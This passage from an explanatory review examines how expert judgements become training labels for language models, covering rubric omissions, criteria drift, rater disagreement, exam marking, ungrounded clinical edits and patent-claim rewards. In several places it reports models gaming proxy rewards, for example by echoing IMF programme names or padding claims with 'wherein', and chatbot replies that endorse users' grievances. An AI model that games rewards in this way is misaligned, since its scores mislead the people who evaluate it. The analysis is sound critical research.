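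OpenAI gives the relative fall in bad replies from those ratings but not the starting rate, so a 39% fall could mean going from 50 bad replies in 100 to about 30, or from 10 to about 6. It also made several changes at once and reports no results for a version trained without the clinicians' work, so their share of the improvement is unknown.

OpenAI has since given clinicians a role closer to pure rule-writing. They helped decide when ChatGPT should create a safety summary, how much of the earlier context matters and how long the model should take it into account.

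### Past decisions as the standard

An institution with good records might not need its experts to write anything. Atashbar (2024) tries this idea with economic policy in *Reinforcement Learning from Experience Feedback*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. The IMF attaches conditions to its loans to governments, and since 2002 a database called MONA has recorded each condition and whether the country met it.

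Atashbar labelled each record "met" or "not met", counting partly met conditions as "met" and those the IMF had waived or delayed as "not met". Atashbar then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict the label from the country, the type of loan and the text of the condition. It scored above 82% on records held out of training. BERT's predicted probability of "met" then served as the reward for training a second model, Llama 2-7B, to propose policies.

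The label doesn't quite capture policy experience, because a government can meet a condition that does its economy no good, or miss one that would have helped. If governments meet easy conditions more often, the reward favours those conditions. A proposal to publish a budget report by June could score higher than a proposal to reform the tax system, whatever their merits.

The evidence that training improved the proposals is also weak, since it consists mainly of three before-and-after examples. When asked about fiscal reform, the original model suggested progressive taxes, better management of spending and more transparency. The trained model suggested fiscal consolidation and cheap loans under a particular IMF programme. All three of the trained model's answers name an IMF programme, while none of the original answers do. The model may have learned to sound like the database without learning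 which policies work. Atashbar also acknowledges that rewarding past successes could make a model resist new policies when conditions change.

### Whether experts can state their criteria

Written standards depend on experts being able to explain how they judge. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this by checking whether an expert's explanation helps a model predict that expert's scores.

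Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. The test data contained 438 proposals. The scores covered six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Each expert later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and their reasons for some of their scores. Lin and colleagues then adapted an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B, to each expert in turn. They used model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's internal numbers, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

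| Information used to edit the model | Average accuracy across the nine experts |
|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 16.1% |
| Expert's background | 29.4% |
| Background and stated criteria | 26.3% |
| Background, criteria and reasoning on examples | 24.3% |

Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. The largest fall was from 31.7% to 18.3%, but some of the others were tiny. One expert's figures would fit a drop from 10 correct scores out of 43 to 9. If the criteria made no real difference and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least seven of the eight changes would be falls about 3.5% of the time.

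Lin and colleagues suggest several explanations. The experts may rely on tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that they use but can't put into words. They may also have rationalised, since they described their criteria only after they had done the scoring. Or their standards may have moved in between. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. (Those percentages would fit as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence on their own.)

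A more mundane explanation is that the method couldn't use the information. Researchers developed model editing mainly to change facts, such as who holds an office, and a paragraph on how someone weighs novelty against market size is not much like a fact. The study covers one editing method, one fairly small model and one task. A language researcher is also probably not an expert on market size in the sense used here. A more convincing test would put the same criteria in the prompt of a current frontier model and have specialists judge work in their own field.

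*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) addresses part of this doubt. The researchers compared a model trained directly on preferences with a large bank of written criteria, which they kept expanding until the search was exhausted. The trained model kept an advantage over the criteria, and it was statistically significant on every task except two with little test data. The researchers don't call this proof of tacit knowledge, because a language model scored all the criteria and someone who knows the field might have written better ones.

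Much of what written standards omit could be written down. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) notes that instructors often mark essays with private criteria in addition to the rubric their students see. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) separates examiners' official standards from the habits that markers pick up with practice, such as how much evidence is enough and when to give partial credit. These habits are closer to tacit knowledge, but a marker could probably explain some of them if asked about a particular script.

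Experts may also leave out conventions because everyone they work with knows them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judge models came closest to human raters when a criterion referred to something visible in the text. They did worse when the criterion's meaning seemed to depend on context, as when raters mark an essay by comparing it with those of other language learners. The data couldn't rule out other causes, such as a reluctance to give top marks.

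Written standards also often leave out priorities. If the firm's standard requires authority at every step and also short memos, it needs to state which matters more when the two conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) shows that a judge model can choose between such requirements without any sign that it has done so, and can still agree with human reviewers often enough to look reliable. Better reasoning helps a judge model apply the rules it has, but it can't recover a priority that nobody wrote down. This omission is fairly easy to fix, because the developers can show Ames a pair of memos that forces the choice and add the answer to the standard.

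### Criteria that change during grading

Showing experts real outputs helps them find these omissions, but it also changes what they ask for. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this effect criteria drift. They watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to start grading to find out what those criteria were.

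Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of mistake, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two practitioners began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One practitioner twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier grades, though they no longer thought it was bad.

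Adding a criterion for an unforeseen mistake is useful. Relaxing "all" to "most" is more worrying, because it may have lowered the standard to the model's level. The original standard may also have been too strict, and there is no way to tell which from the study. The participants were experts in software, not in a profession such as law, and had at most 40 minutes with the tool in each session. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on what the model happened to produce.

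Later studies found similar changes. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts set criteria before and after seeing outputs, and some of their original themes became less common afterwards. The researchers suggest that concrete examples may have narrowed the experts' attention, and ask how much of the change was real drift and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators became more familiar with their criteria over two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to count the sources instead of checking them.

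Developers can also lose track of the experts' current view. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that showed experts a chatbot's answers beside a judge model's scores so that they could correct the draft criteria. This is a good way to catch a misreading, but the developers later did some of the evaluation themselves because they thought they had a fair idea of how the experts would apply the criteria. If the experts' standards had changed since those sessions, the developers would have been applying outdated ones.

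Labels from the first and third rounds may therefore reflect different standards, even though the wording is the same. Shan and Shao propose measuring this drift for each criterion as one minus the correlation between its current and original scores for the same outputs, although nobody has yet validated the measure. The hypothetical firm could do something similar by having Ames regrade 20 first-round memos in every later round, without seeing the old grades. If the correlation were 0.6, the drift would be 0.4, and the firm would need to ask Ames why before pooling the labels. Ames might have learned to spot a fault that was missed in the first round, in which case the old labels need correcting, or might just have got used to the way the model writes.

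## Disagreement among experts

If Ames regrades old memos, the firm can tell whether Ames's standard has changed. It also needs to know whether Ames, Boyd and Cole started with the same standard. A reward model trained on their pooled labels gives each draft a single score, which makes sense only if the lawyers mostly agree or their differences cancel out.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which independent reviewers give the same label to the same item. The percentage of matching labels can mislead. If two reviewers each approve 90% of memos but pick them at random, they still agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians therefore correct for the agreement expected by chance.

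Krippendorff's alpha does this by comparing the gaps between scores for the same item with the gaps between scores in general. For ordinary numerical scores:

alpha = 1 − (average squared gap within an item) / (average squared gap between any two scores)

Suppose Ames scores four memos 5, 4, 3 and 2, and Boyd scores the same memos 4, 3, 2 and 1. The squared difference between their scores is 1 for every memo. The average squared difference across all pairs of the eight scores is 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43, or 0.71. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule, data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to support conclusions.

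The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to differences between reviewers and random error. For the same eight scores it is 0.77. One widely used scale calls anything below 0.40 poor and 0.75 or above excellent. (A third measure, Cohen's kappa, compares two reviewers and also equals 1 when they agree perfectly.)

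All these measures depend on how varied the items are. If every memo is good, small differences of opinion make up most of the variation, and measured agreement can be very low even though no two lawyers are ever more than a point apart. A low figure also doesn't show why the experts disagree. Ames and Boyd put the four memos in exactly the same order, and all of their disagreement comes from Boyd marking one point lower.

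### Three kinds of disagreement

The cause matters because it determines the remedy.

Random error is the easiest to deal with. If Cole is tired and picks the wrong draft, the firm can collect more labels so that the mistakes cancel out. When one reviewer's scores have an intraclass correlation of r, the average of k reviewers' scores has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.5, averaging three lawyers' scores raises the reliability to 0.75.

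If Boyd is consistently too harsh or too lenient, marking more memos won't average out the error. But the error is predictable, so the firm can adjust for it, such as by adding a point to Boyd's scores if they are too low, or ask Boyd to compare memos instead of scoring them.

Experts can also disagree on principle. Suppose Ames thinks a memo should commit to an answer, while Cole thinks it should set out the risks and let the client choose. Each would give the same labels again next week, and adjusting their scores wouldn't reconcile them. Someone has to decide which kind of memo the firm wants, or when it wants each.

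### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied disagreement among experts in mental health. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, giving 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and practising on examples. Each then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. This produced 1,080 reviews and 8,640 scores.

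| Factor | Intraclass correlation, one psychiatrist | Same, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
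| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Every figure in the first column is poor on the usual scale. Differences between the responses accounted for about 27% of the variation in scores across all factors combined.

Much of the disagreement came from some psychiatrists consistently scoring higher than others. Psychiatrist A averaged 4.19, B 3.76 and C 3.64. The widest gap was on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response acknowledges the limits of an AI. Psychiatrist A averaged 3.8 on boundaries, while C averaged 2.1 and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2.

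This gap also helps explain the negative alpha, because alpha can fall below zero when one reviewer consistently scores higher than another. If one reviewer gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, the squared difference within each response is 4, while for two scores picked at random from the full set it averages only about 2. Alpha is then about −1, even though neither reviewer has ranked anything in the opposite order. Jafari and colleagues read the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. However, the intraclass correlation for boundaries was low but positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists' rankings weren't reversed.

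The interviews gave reasons for the gap. A cared most about whether a response could hurt someone, and was satisfied on boundaries if the response wasn't presented as therapy and suggested professional help. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. C stressed how little information a model has about a user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response stated outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. A sensible psychiatrist could hold any of these positions. Adding 1.7 points to C's scores would close the gap in the averages, but would hide an objection C had to nearly every response.

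The psychiatrists disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics, but by about a seventh of a point at most. The paper measures disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean, so scores of 4, 4 and 3 give 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67. The average was 0.598 for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, against 0.461 for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest of the ten categories. The paper stresses that disagreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, but it was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations.

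It is hard to know how far these findings generalise. Three raters are too few to separate a clinical philosophy from one person's habits. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have given a different score the second time. The interviews came after the scoring, so the psychiatrists' explanations may be partly rationalisation. The coefficients may also be low partly because four capable models wrote fairly similar responses.

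The account of C as the strictest of the three has another problem. The paper interprets C's very high scores on the two harm factors (4.73 and 4.78) as a sign that C saw more danger, but it also defines 5 as the best score on every factor, which would mean C saw less danger.

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which seems about right. It shows that careful, qualified people can share a rubric and a training session and still produce labels that mostly reflect who did the scoring, but it doesn't show how common this is. Agreement also varied with the model being scored. On boundaries, the average distance was 0.921 for GPT-5's responses, well above the averages for the other three models, so a developer can't measure agreement in round one and assume it will hold for a later version.

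### Lawyers reading the same regulation

Legal reviewers agreed more closely in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can judge compliance with the EU's AI Act. A language model wrote 120 extracts from the technical documents of fictional AI systems. Six people with legal training, including law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, scored how likely each system was to comply with a particular article of the Act. Each extract received three scores, and agreement between reviewers, measured by alpha, was 0.651.

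Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one who scored about 0.9 points low and another who scored 0.6 points high. Without them, alpha rose to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept everyone's scores in their analysis to avoid choosing annotators after seeing the results. That was wise, because removing the people who disagree most will nearly always raise agreement. If the severe annotator knew the Act best, the remaining labels would be more consistent but less accurate. Correcting each annotator's average would adjust for severity and leniency without discarding anyone's judgement.

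The difference in alpha is weak evidence that lawyers agree more than psychiatrists, because the lawyers scored extracts that differed a great deal, which raises alpha in any profession. The researchers had steered a third of the extracts towards compliance and the rest towards violations, and 46% of the scores were either 1 or 5. The lawyers also had a written law to apply, which probably helped them agree.

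### How examiners check each other

School examiners have worked on this problem for much longer and on a far larger scale. In summer 2025, exam boards in England filled about 73,000 examiner contracts to mark more than 17 million scripts, according to the annual delivery report of Ofqual (2025), the exam regulator. Before marking starts, examiners train on the mark scheme for their paper, a process called standardisation, and those who don't pass can't mark.

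Boards then keep checking examiners with seeded scripts, which Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira describe in *Marking consistency metrics*. Senior examiners mark some answers in advance and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The board mixes these answers into an examiner's allocation, typically about one in twenty, without identifying them. An examiner whose mark falls outside the permitted range may get guidance or retraining, or may have to stop marking.

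Boards also treat severity and random error differently. When examiners mark on paper, senior colleagues check samples of their work. Ofqual reports that if an examiner is consistently too harsh or too lenient, the board may adjust the marks. If the examiner is inconsistent, the board stops them from marking and reviews the work they have already marked.

When examiners disagree on principle, exam boards defer to the senior examiner. Williamson points out in *Principles of AI use in marking* that an essay may have several legitimate marks. Comparing a mark with the senior examiner's then measures agreement more than accuracy. Students need a single grade, so someone's mark has to count, but this doesn't show that the senior examiner was right.

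Even with these checks, agreement depends heavily on the subject. Using 2017 data, Rhead and colleagues estimated that a student's chance of receiving the definitive grade was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The chance of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 for every qualification. They also note that a board could improve its figures by choosing seeds that are easy to mark. A company that sells labels would be just as tempted to do this.

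Schools can ask for a review of a mark they doubt. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) covers the exams that students in England mostly take at 16 (GCSEs) and at 17 or 18 (AS and A levels). Reviewers changed 37.3% of the GCSE marks they looked at and 44.3% of the AS and A level marks, often by a single mark. About 24% of challenged grades changed, or 1.1% of all grades awarded.

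Neither the high figure nor the low one is the error rate. Reviews covered only 2.9% of entries, and Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual’s new exam data reveals about grading errors*, asks how many mistakes remain in the rest. But schools don't choose papers for review at random. The GCSE grade they challenged most was a 3, just below the 4 that students often need for further study, and papers that an examiner marked too harshly are more likely to receive a 3.

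Reviewers changed 76.2% of the marks they reviewed on one GCSE economics paper but only 17.3% on one English language paper, even though examiners find it hard to agree on marks in English. This may be because reviewers correct errors but leave defensible marks unchanged. An exam board would need to re-mark a random sample to find out how often examiners disagree. Similarly, a developer would need to relabel a random sample of its data to find out how reliable its labels are.

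### What averaging does

Suppose three lawyers, Ames, Boyd and Cole, score one memo 5, 5 and 1, and another 4, 4 and 3. Both average 3.67, so a reward model trained on averages receives the same label for both. But all three lawyers think the second memo is fairly good, while Cole thinks the first is very bad. Cole may have misread the first memo, or may be the only one who noticed that it cites an overruled case.

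In *AIReg-Bench*, three annotators gave scores of 1, 5 and 5 to the same extract about a credit-scoring system. Marino and colleagues used the median score when they tested models, so the reference score for that extract was 5, the same as if all three annotators had given it a 5.

Comparisons lose the same information. If two of the three lawyers prefer draft B and training uses all three votes, the Bradley–Terry formula fits the votes best when B scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) above A. The gap would be the same whether all three found the drafts nearly equal or two strongly preferred B and the third thought B was negligent.

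Collecting more opinions solves only part of the problem. By the formula above, about 32 psychiatrists would raise the reliability of the average boundaries score to 0.75. But that average would still fall between the scores of people who want an explicit disclaimer and people who don't, so it might describe a response that neither group would choose.

This is the main argument for keeping disagreement in the data. Jafari and colleagues add that averaging determines which users bear the risk. Strict boundaries may stop some users from relying too much on a chatbot, but may also drive away people who have no other support. Averaging resolves that trade-off without anyone having argued for the result.

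Keeping three labels in the training data seems only to postpone the choice between them, because a deployed model still has to give one answer. When somebody writes to a chatbot about suicide, for example, the response either says that it comes from an AI or it doesn't. But developers can make the choice better if they can see what the experts disagreed about. The answer also doesn't have to be the same for everyone. A crisis line could give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. This is much harder for a general chatbot, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, because the model may not know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

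### Ways to use disagreement

Adjudication means that reviewers discuss a disputed item or pass it to someone senior. For example, when two examiners mark the same answer independently, some exam boards take the higher mark unless the two are too far apart, and others take the senior examiner's mark. Adjudication works well when the dispute is about a fact, such as whether the courts have abandoned a legal test.

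Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists, and worry that longer discussion would mostly produce conformity. Psychiatrist B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Still, part of the dispute looks fixable, because the three could probably have agreed on whether a response says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. If the rubric recorded those as separate yes-or-no items, the developers could decide openly how much each should count. Jafari and colleagues didn't test this.

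Developers can also model each reviewer separately. In jury learning, for example, a model predicts how each labeller would judge an output, and the developers choose whose predicted votes to count. This preserves principled differences and makes the choice of experts explicit, but it needs a lot of data from each person. The hypothetical firm would have only 100 comparisons per lawyer in a round. Lin and colleagues also got poor results when they adapted a model to individual experts.

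The best training result comes from labels that include uncertainty. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) treat agreement among labellers as a sign of how strong a preference is. Their method ranks pairs of chatbot answers by agreement and trains the reward model to score the two answers further apart when labellers agree more. They tested it on MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 such pairs with four labels each.

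Take one pair on which all four labellers agree and another that splits them three to one. For each pair, s is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The method gives the ranking "unanimous pair, split pair, zero" this probability:

P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

If the unanimous pair has a gap of 2 and the split pair a gap of 1, P is 0.49. If the gaps are swapped, P is 0.22. Training raises P, so it pushes the unanimous pair's gap above the split pair's. The zero at the end of the ranking discourages negative gaps, which would mean the reward model had the preference backwards.

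Compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, this raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. It also matched the ordinary method's final result on that test with about 30% fewer pairs. When labellers instead stated whether their preference was slight or clear, the gain was only 0.6 points and could have been chance. Their response times were not a useful signal, perhaps because they also had to give reasons and other ratings.

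Kaufmann and colleagues tested reward models but did not train a chatbot with them. Their method also assumes that disagreement means a weak preference. That is reasonable for two similar answers about holiday plans but would be wrong for the psychiatrists, who disagreed because each had a firm view. A developer would need to know why its experts disagreed before using the method on a topic like suicide.

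People can also use disagreement to choose what to check. The firm could have a partner review any type of memo its lawyers disagree about before it reaches a client. Jafari and colleagues recommend something similar, and they also suggest measuring reliability for each criterion before deciding whether to average its ratings. By their own thresholds, though, the reliability of even the three psychiatrists' averaged ratings was no better than fair on any factor, so this advice would leave them little they could comfortably average.

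### Whether experts label better

Even when experts disagree this much, a developer can't judge whether they are worth paying for by agreement alone, because three people who know nothing about tax may all prefer the same wrong memo.

MultiPref seems well suited to testing whether experts' labels train a better model, since each pair has two labels from crowd workers and two from people with relevant expertise. Including experts didn't guarantee consistent labels, however. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports low overall agreement for MultiPref, with a kappa of 0.268, against 0.389 for HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs split the labellers in a way that went beyond slight preferences. But these figures pool the labellers, as does the experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues, so neither shows whether training on only the experts' half of the labels would produce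 a better model.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared expert and lay raters directly in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, in its default style, as a friend, and as a therapist. Raters looked for three kinds of behaviour: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of what happened and who was to blame. Endorsement may be deserved, but it can also strengthen a mistaken grievance. The experts were two people from a university's counselling programme, and the lay raters were 94 US adults.

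| Agreement | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two experts (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Between lay raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Average lay score with average expert score (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The experts agreed with each other much more than the lay raters did. A majority of lay raters spotted an endorsement in 18 of the 30 cases where both experts had marked one, and they rarely saw endorsement that wasn't there. They also rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, although the friend endorsed more and reframed less. A developer who trained a model on lay helpfulness ratings would therefore have little reason to expect it to learn the difference.

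This is decent evidence that people with clinical training notice something that users miss, but the comparison favours the experts. Their joint verdict was the answer key, so they couldn't be marked wrong, and the key left out the cases on which they disagreed. On endorsement, where the lay raters did worst, the experts also struggled, and the margin of error on their agreement runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The experts also had more practice, since each coded 60 replies while each lay rater saw three. Some of their advantage may come from familiarity with the task, which anyone could gain from a few hours of training by a developer.

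Chi and colleagues also found that two judge models matched the experts' average fairly well, with kappas from 0.63 to 0.72. Developers might therefore use a few experts to check a judge model and let the model do most of the labelling, which looks sensible for soothing and reframing. But the two experts often disagreed about endorsement, so a judge's close match to their average wouldn't show which expert it should have followed.

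## Labels taken from ordinary professional work

The firm could also collect labels without paying for any reviews. Boyd already has to read and correct the assistant's draft of the memo on the delivery driver before it goes to the client. If the firm's software keeps both versions, the developers can train on the corrected text. People produce labels like this as a by-product of their jobs when they edit drafts, approve work, or make official decisions such as granting a patent. (Lawyers who sort documents for a lawsuit produce similar labels, which a later section covers.) A commissioned review, by contrast, exists only because a developer asked for it, and it comes with instructions about what to judge.

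Hospitals, universities and patent offices produce by-product labels every working day. These labels cost little beyond storage, whereas the firm's 450 hours of commissioned review could cost $135,000. They also come from people who have more at stake than hired graders do. Boyd answers to the client for any mistake in the memo, while a contractor who grades drafts for a data vendor risks at most losing the contract.

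The weakness of these labels is that Boyd edits to finish this client's memo, not to teach a model to write the next one. Boyd might add a fact that the client mentioned on the phone, swap in a favourite phrase, or leave a weak paragraph alone because the client is waiting. The saved file doesn't record which of these happened.

### A lab result the model never saw

Suppose a hospital's model drafts discharge summaries from patients' notes. One draft ends by recommending that the patient continue lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium. After a call from the laboratory, the doctor changes the ending to say that the patient's potassium reached 5.9 that morning and that the team has stopped the drug. The edit is correct, but the notes given to the model did not include that result.

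Training on the edited summary makes that text more probable given those notes. The model can't learn to find the result, because there was nothing to find. It can learn only how often doctors add one. Say they add a potassium result to 40 of every 100 summaries for patients on this drug, and nothing in the notes distinguishes those 40 patients from the rest. If the model gives probability p to adding a result, its average training penalty for that choice is:

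−0.4 ln(p) − 0.6 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest at p = 0.4. Training therefore favours a model that reports a potassium result for about 40% of such patients, whether or not anybody tested them, and that picks a number doctors often write. Training on a comparison between the draft and the doctor's version doesn't help, since that also makes the doctor's version more probable relative to the draft.

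Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, call this an ungrounded edit, meaning a change to the clinical content that can't be explained from the model's input. Five of the six researchers list an affiliation with Abridge AI, a company that sells software for writing medical notes. The team studied 30,000 anonymised encounters from more than 50 specialties. In each one, software of this kind had drafted a note from the audio of the consultation, and a clinician had edited it.

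They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. An AI tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 by hand and confirmed 80% of the flags, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%. With only 20 notes checked, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 33% to 52%, and the calculation leaves out any ungrounded edits the tagger missed.

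Jeong and colleagues classify edits in three ways. An edit is clinical if it changes the medical content, for example by correcting an error, filling a gap or making a diagnosis sound less certain. It is non-clinical if it changes only format or style. A clinical edit is grounded if the model's input supports it, and ungrounded otherwise. An edit is global if most clinicians would make it, and personal if it reflects one clinician's taste, such as a liking for bullet points.

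### Training on raw and filtered edits

Real edits of this kind aren't public, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them using 5,821 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small open models drafted a summary of each hospital stay from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written, so the details it added came from real clinicians. Nurse practitioners examined 25 edits and judged them all reasonable.

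The researchers then trained each model to imitate the edited summaries, either raw or filtered. GPT-5.5 did the filtering by comparing every edit with the notes and reversing any that the notes didn't support. The effect is clearest in the results for Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Training data | Match with the clinician's summary (0 to 1) | Claims that the notes support | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
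| None (original model) | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| Raw edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.9 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits removed | 0.372 | 81.1% | 2.4 |
| All tagged ungrounded edits removed | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.3 |

Training on raw edits raised the match because the model covered more of what clinicians consider important. But the share of claims without support in the notes also rose, from 10% to about 25%. Filtering the edits kept 93% of the improvement in the match and reversed most of this increase. A developer who had measured only the match would have preferred the raw edits and released a model that makes more unsupported claims.

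The other two models also became less faithful to the notes after training on raw edits, though Gemma-3-4B's accuracy score fell only from 2.32 to 2.14. For eight of ten admissions, nurse practitioners judged the original model's summary better grounded than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The model trained on grounded edits did at least as well as the original in nine of the ten.

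Training on the clinicians' own summaries, with no simulated editing, also made all three models less grounded, so GPT-5.5's poor imitation of a doctor probably isn't the full explanation. The cause seems to be that clinicians know things the model doesn't.

The size of the effect is less certain. The simulated edits nearly tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 words to 305. A busy doctor probably changes less, so real edits may do less harm. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the clinicians had, which would make some edits look ungrounded when they weren't. The filter is also imperfect. The tagger agreed with clinicians about grounding on 75 to 80% of edits, and when Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead, the share of supported claims recovered only to 83.5%.

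Ungrounded edits are worth keeping as a record of what information the model lacks, but not as text for it to imitate. If doctors keep adding potassium results, the hospital could give the model access to the laboratory system, and those additions would then be grounded.

### Drafts that teachers choose between

A developer can also adjust the work slightly so that it produces better labels. *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, 2025) describes doing this in a university probability course with about 300 students a term. Teaching assistants already had to write comments on every student's answers. New software showed them two drafts of each comment, one from GPT-4o and one from a small Llama model that the researchers were training. The teaching assistants could pick a draft, edit one or write a new comment. The drafts had no effect on grades.

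If the assistant picked a draft unchanged, the software recorded one comparison, ranking that draft above the other. If the assistant edited a draft or wrote a new comment, the software recorded two, ranking the assistant's text above each draft. After each assignment, the researchers trained the Llama model on these comparisons by direct preference optimisation, using 1,408 examples on average. The new version then drafted comments for the next assignment.

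In a blind test, ten current and former members of the course staff preferred comments from the fourth version of the trained model 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time. They rated the trained model's comments 3.13 out of 5 for insight, against 2.79 for GPT-4o and 2.82 for the Llama model before it had learned from any comparisons. The last comparison matters most for judging the loop, because it suggests that the assistants' choices added something beyond imitation of old comments. Beating a much larger model is a good result for a small one, but the test included only one version from the loop, so it doesn't show that each round improved on the one before.

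The assistants' choices during the course don't show that either.

| Round | Assistant wrote the comment | Trained model's draft | GPT-4o's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before any comparisons) | 71.2% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 49.2% | 29.7% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 16.3% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 58.7% | 27.5% | 13.8% |

A software fault spoiled the fourth round. The trained model led GPT-4o from round 2 onwards, but in three of these four rounds the assistants wrote most of the comments themselves. The setback in round 3 coincided with a new term. Every assignment had new problems and a single assistant graded each problem, so it is impossible to tell whether better results came from a better model, easier problems or more lenient graders. With only one grader per problem, the model may also have learned individual graders' habits along with the course's standards.

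The trained model may have got worse at suggesting how to improve. A judge model scored it at 0.16 on this measure, GPT-4o at 0.23 and the teachers at 0.32. But the human evaluators listed actionable suggestions among their reasons for preferring the trained model, so the scores are hard to interpret. Woodrow and colleagues did not measure whether students learned more. Assistants may prefer comments that sound right to them, and only the students' later work could show whether those comments help.

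### What the grant of a patent measures

Patent offices have produced expert decisions for far longer than AI companies have. An applicant files claims, sentences that define what the patent would cover. An examiner searches for earlier inventions and usually rejects claims that are too broad. The applicant narrows them, and the two sides repeat this until the office grants the patent or the applicant gives up.

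Lee (2024), in *InstructPatentGPT*, treated patent examination as a ready-made feedback loop. Lee trained reward models to distinguish the first claim of granted US patents from the first claim of published applications in eight areas of AI technology, and the models were right 70 to 77% of the time. Lee then used them to train a language model that writes claims. The average share of its claims that the reward models classed as granted rose from 51% to 72%.

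This is an early proof of concept, and the increase shows only that training raised the score it was designed to raise. Lee warns that a higher score doesn't mean an examiner would grant more of the claims, and found no clear link between the training and the quality of the text.

The labels explain much of this. Lee found the ungranted examples through a table linking applications to granted patents, so they seem to be mostly earlier versions of claims that the patent office later granted. If so, the reward models learned how claims change during negotiation, not which inventions deserve a patent. Claims mostly get longer during negotiation, because each added condition narrows what the patent covers and makes an earlier invention less likely to match it. In the machine-learning data, granted claims were 57% longer on average than those in applications. Applicants usually want a short claim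 that covers a lot, so a model that aims at grants may write claims that are easy to get but not worth much.

In a separate experiment, Lee rewarded the model directly for words such as "wherein", which introduce these conditions. One claim eventually contained 173 of them, and the model's output later became useless.
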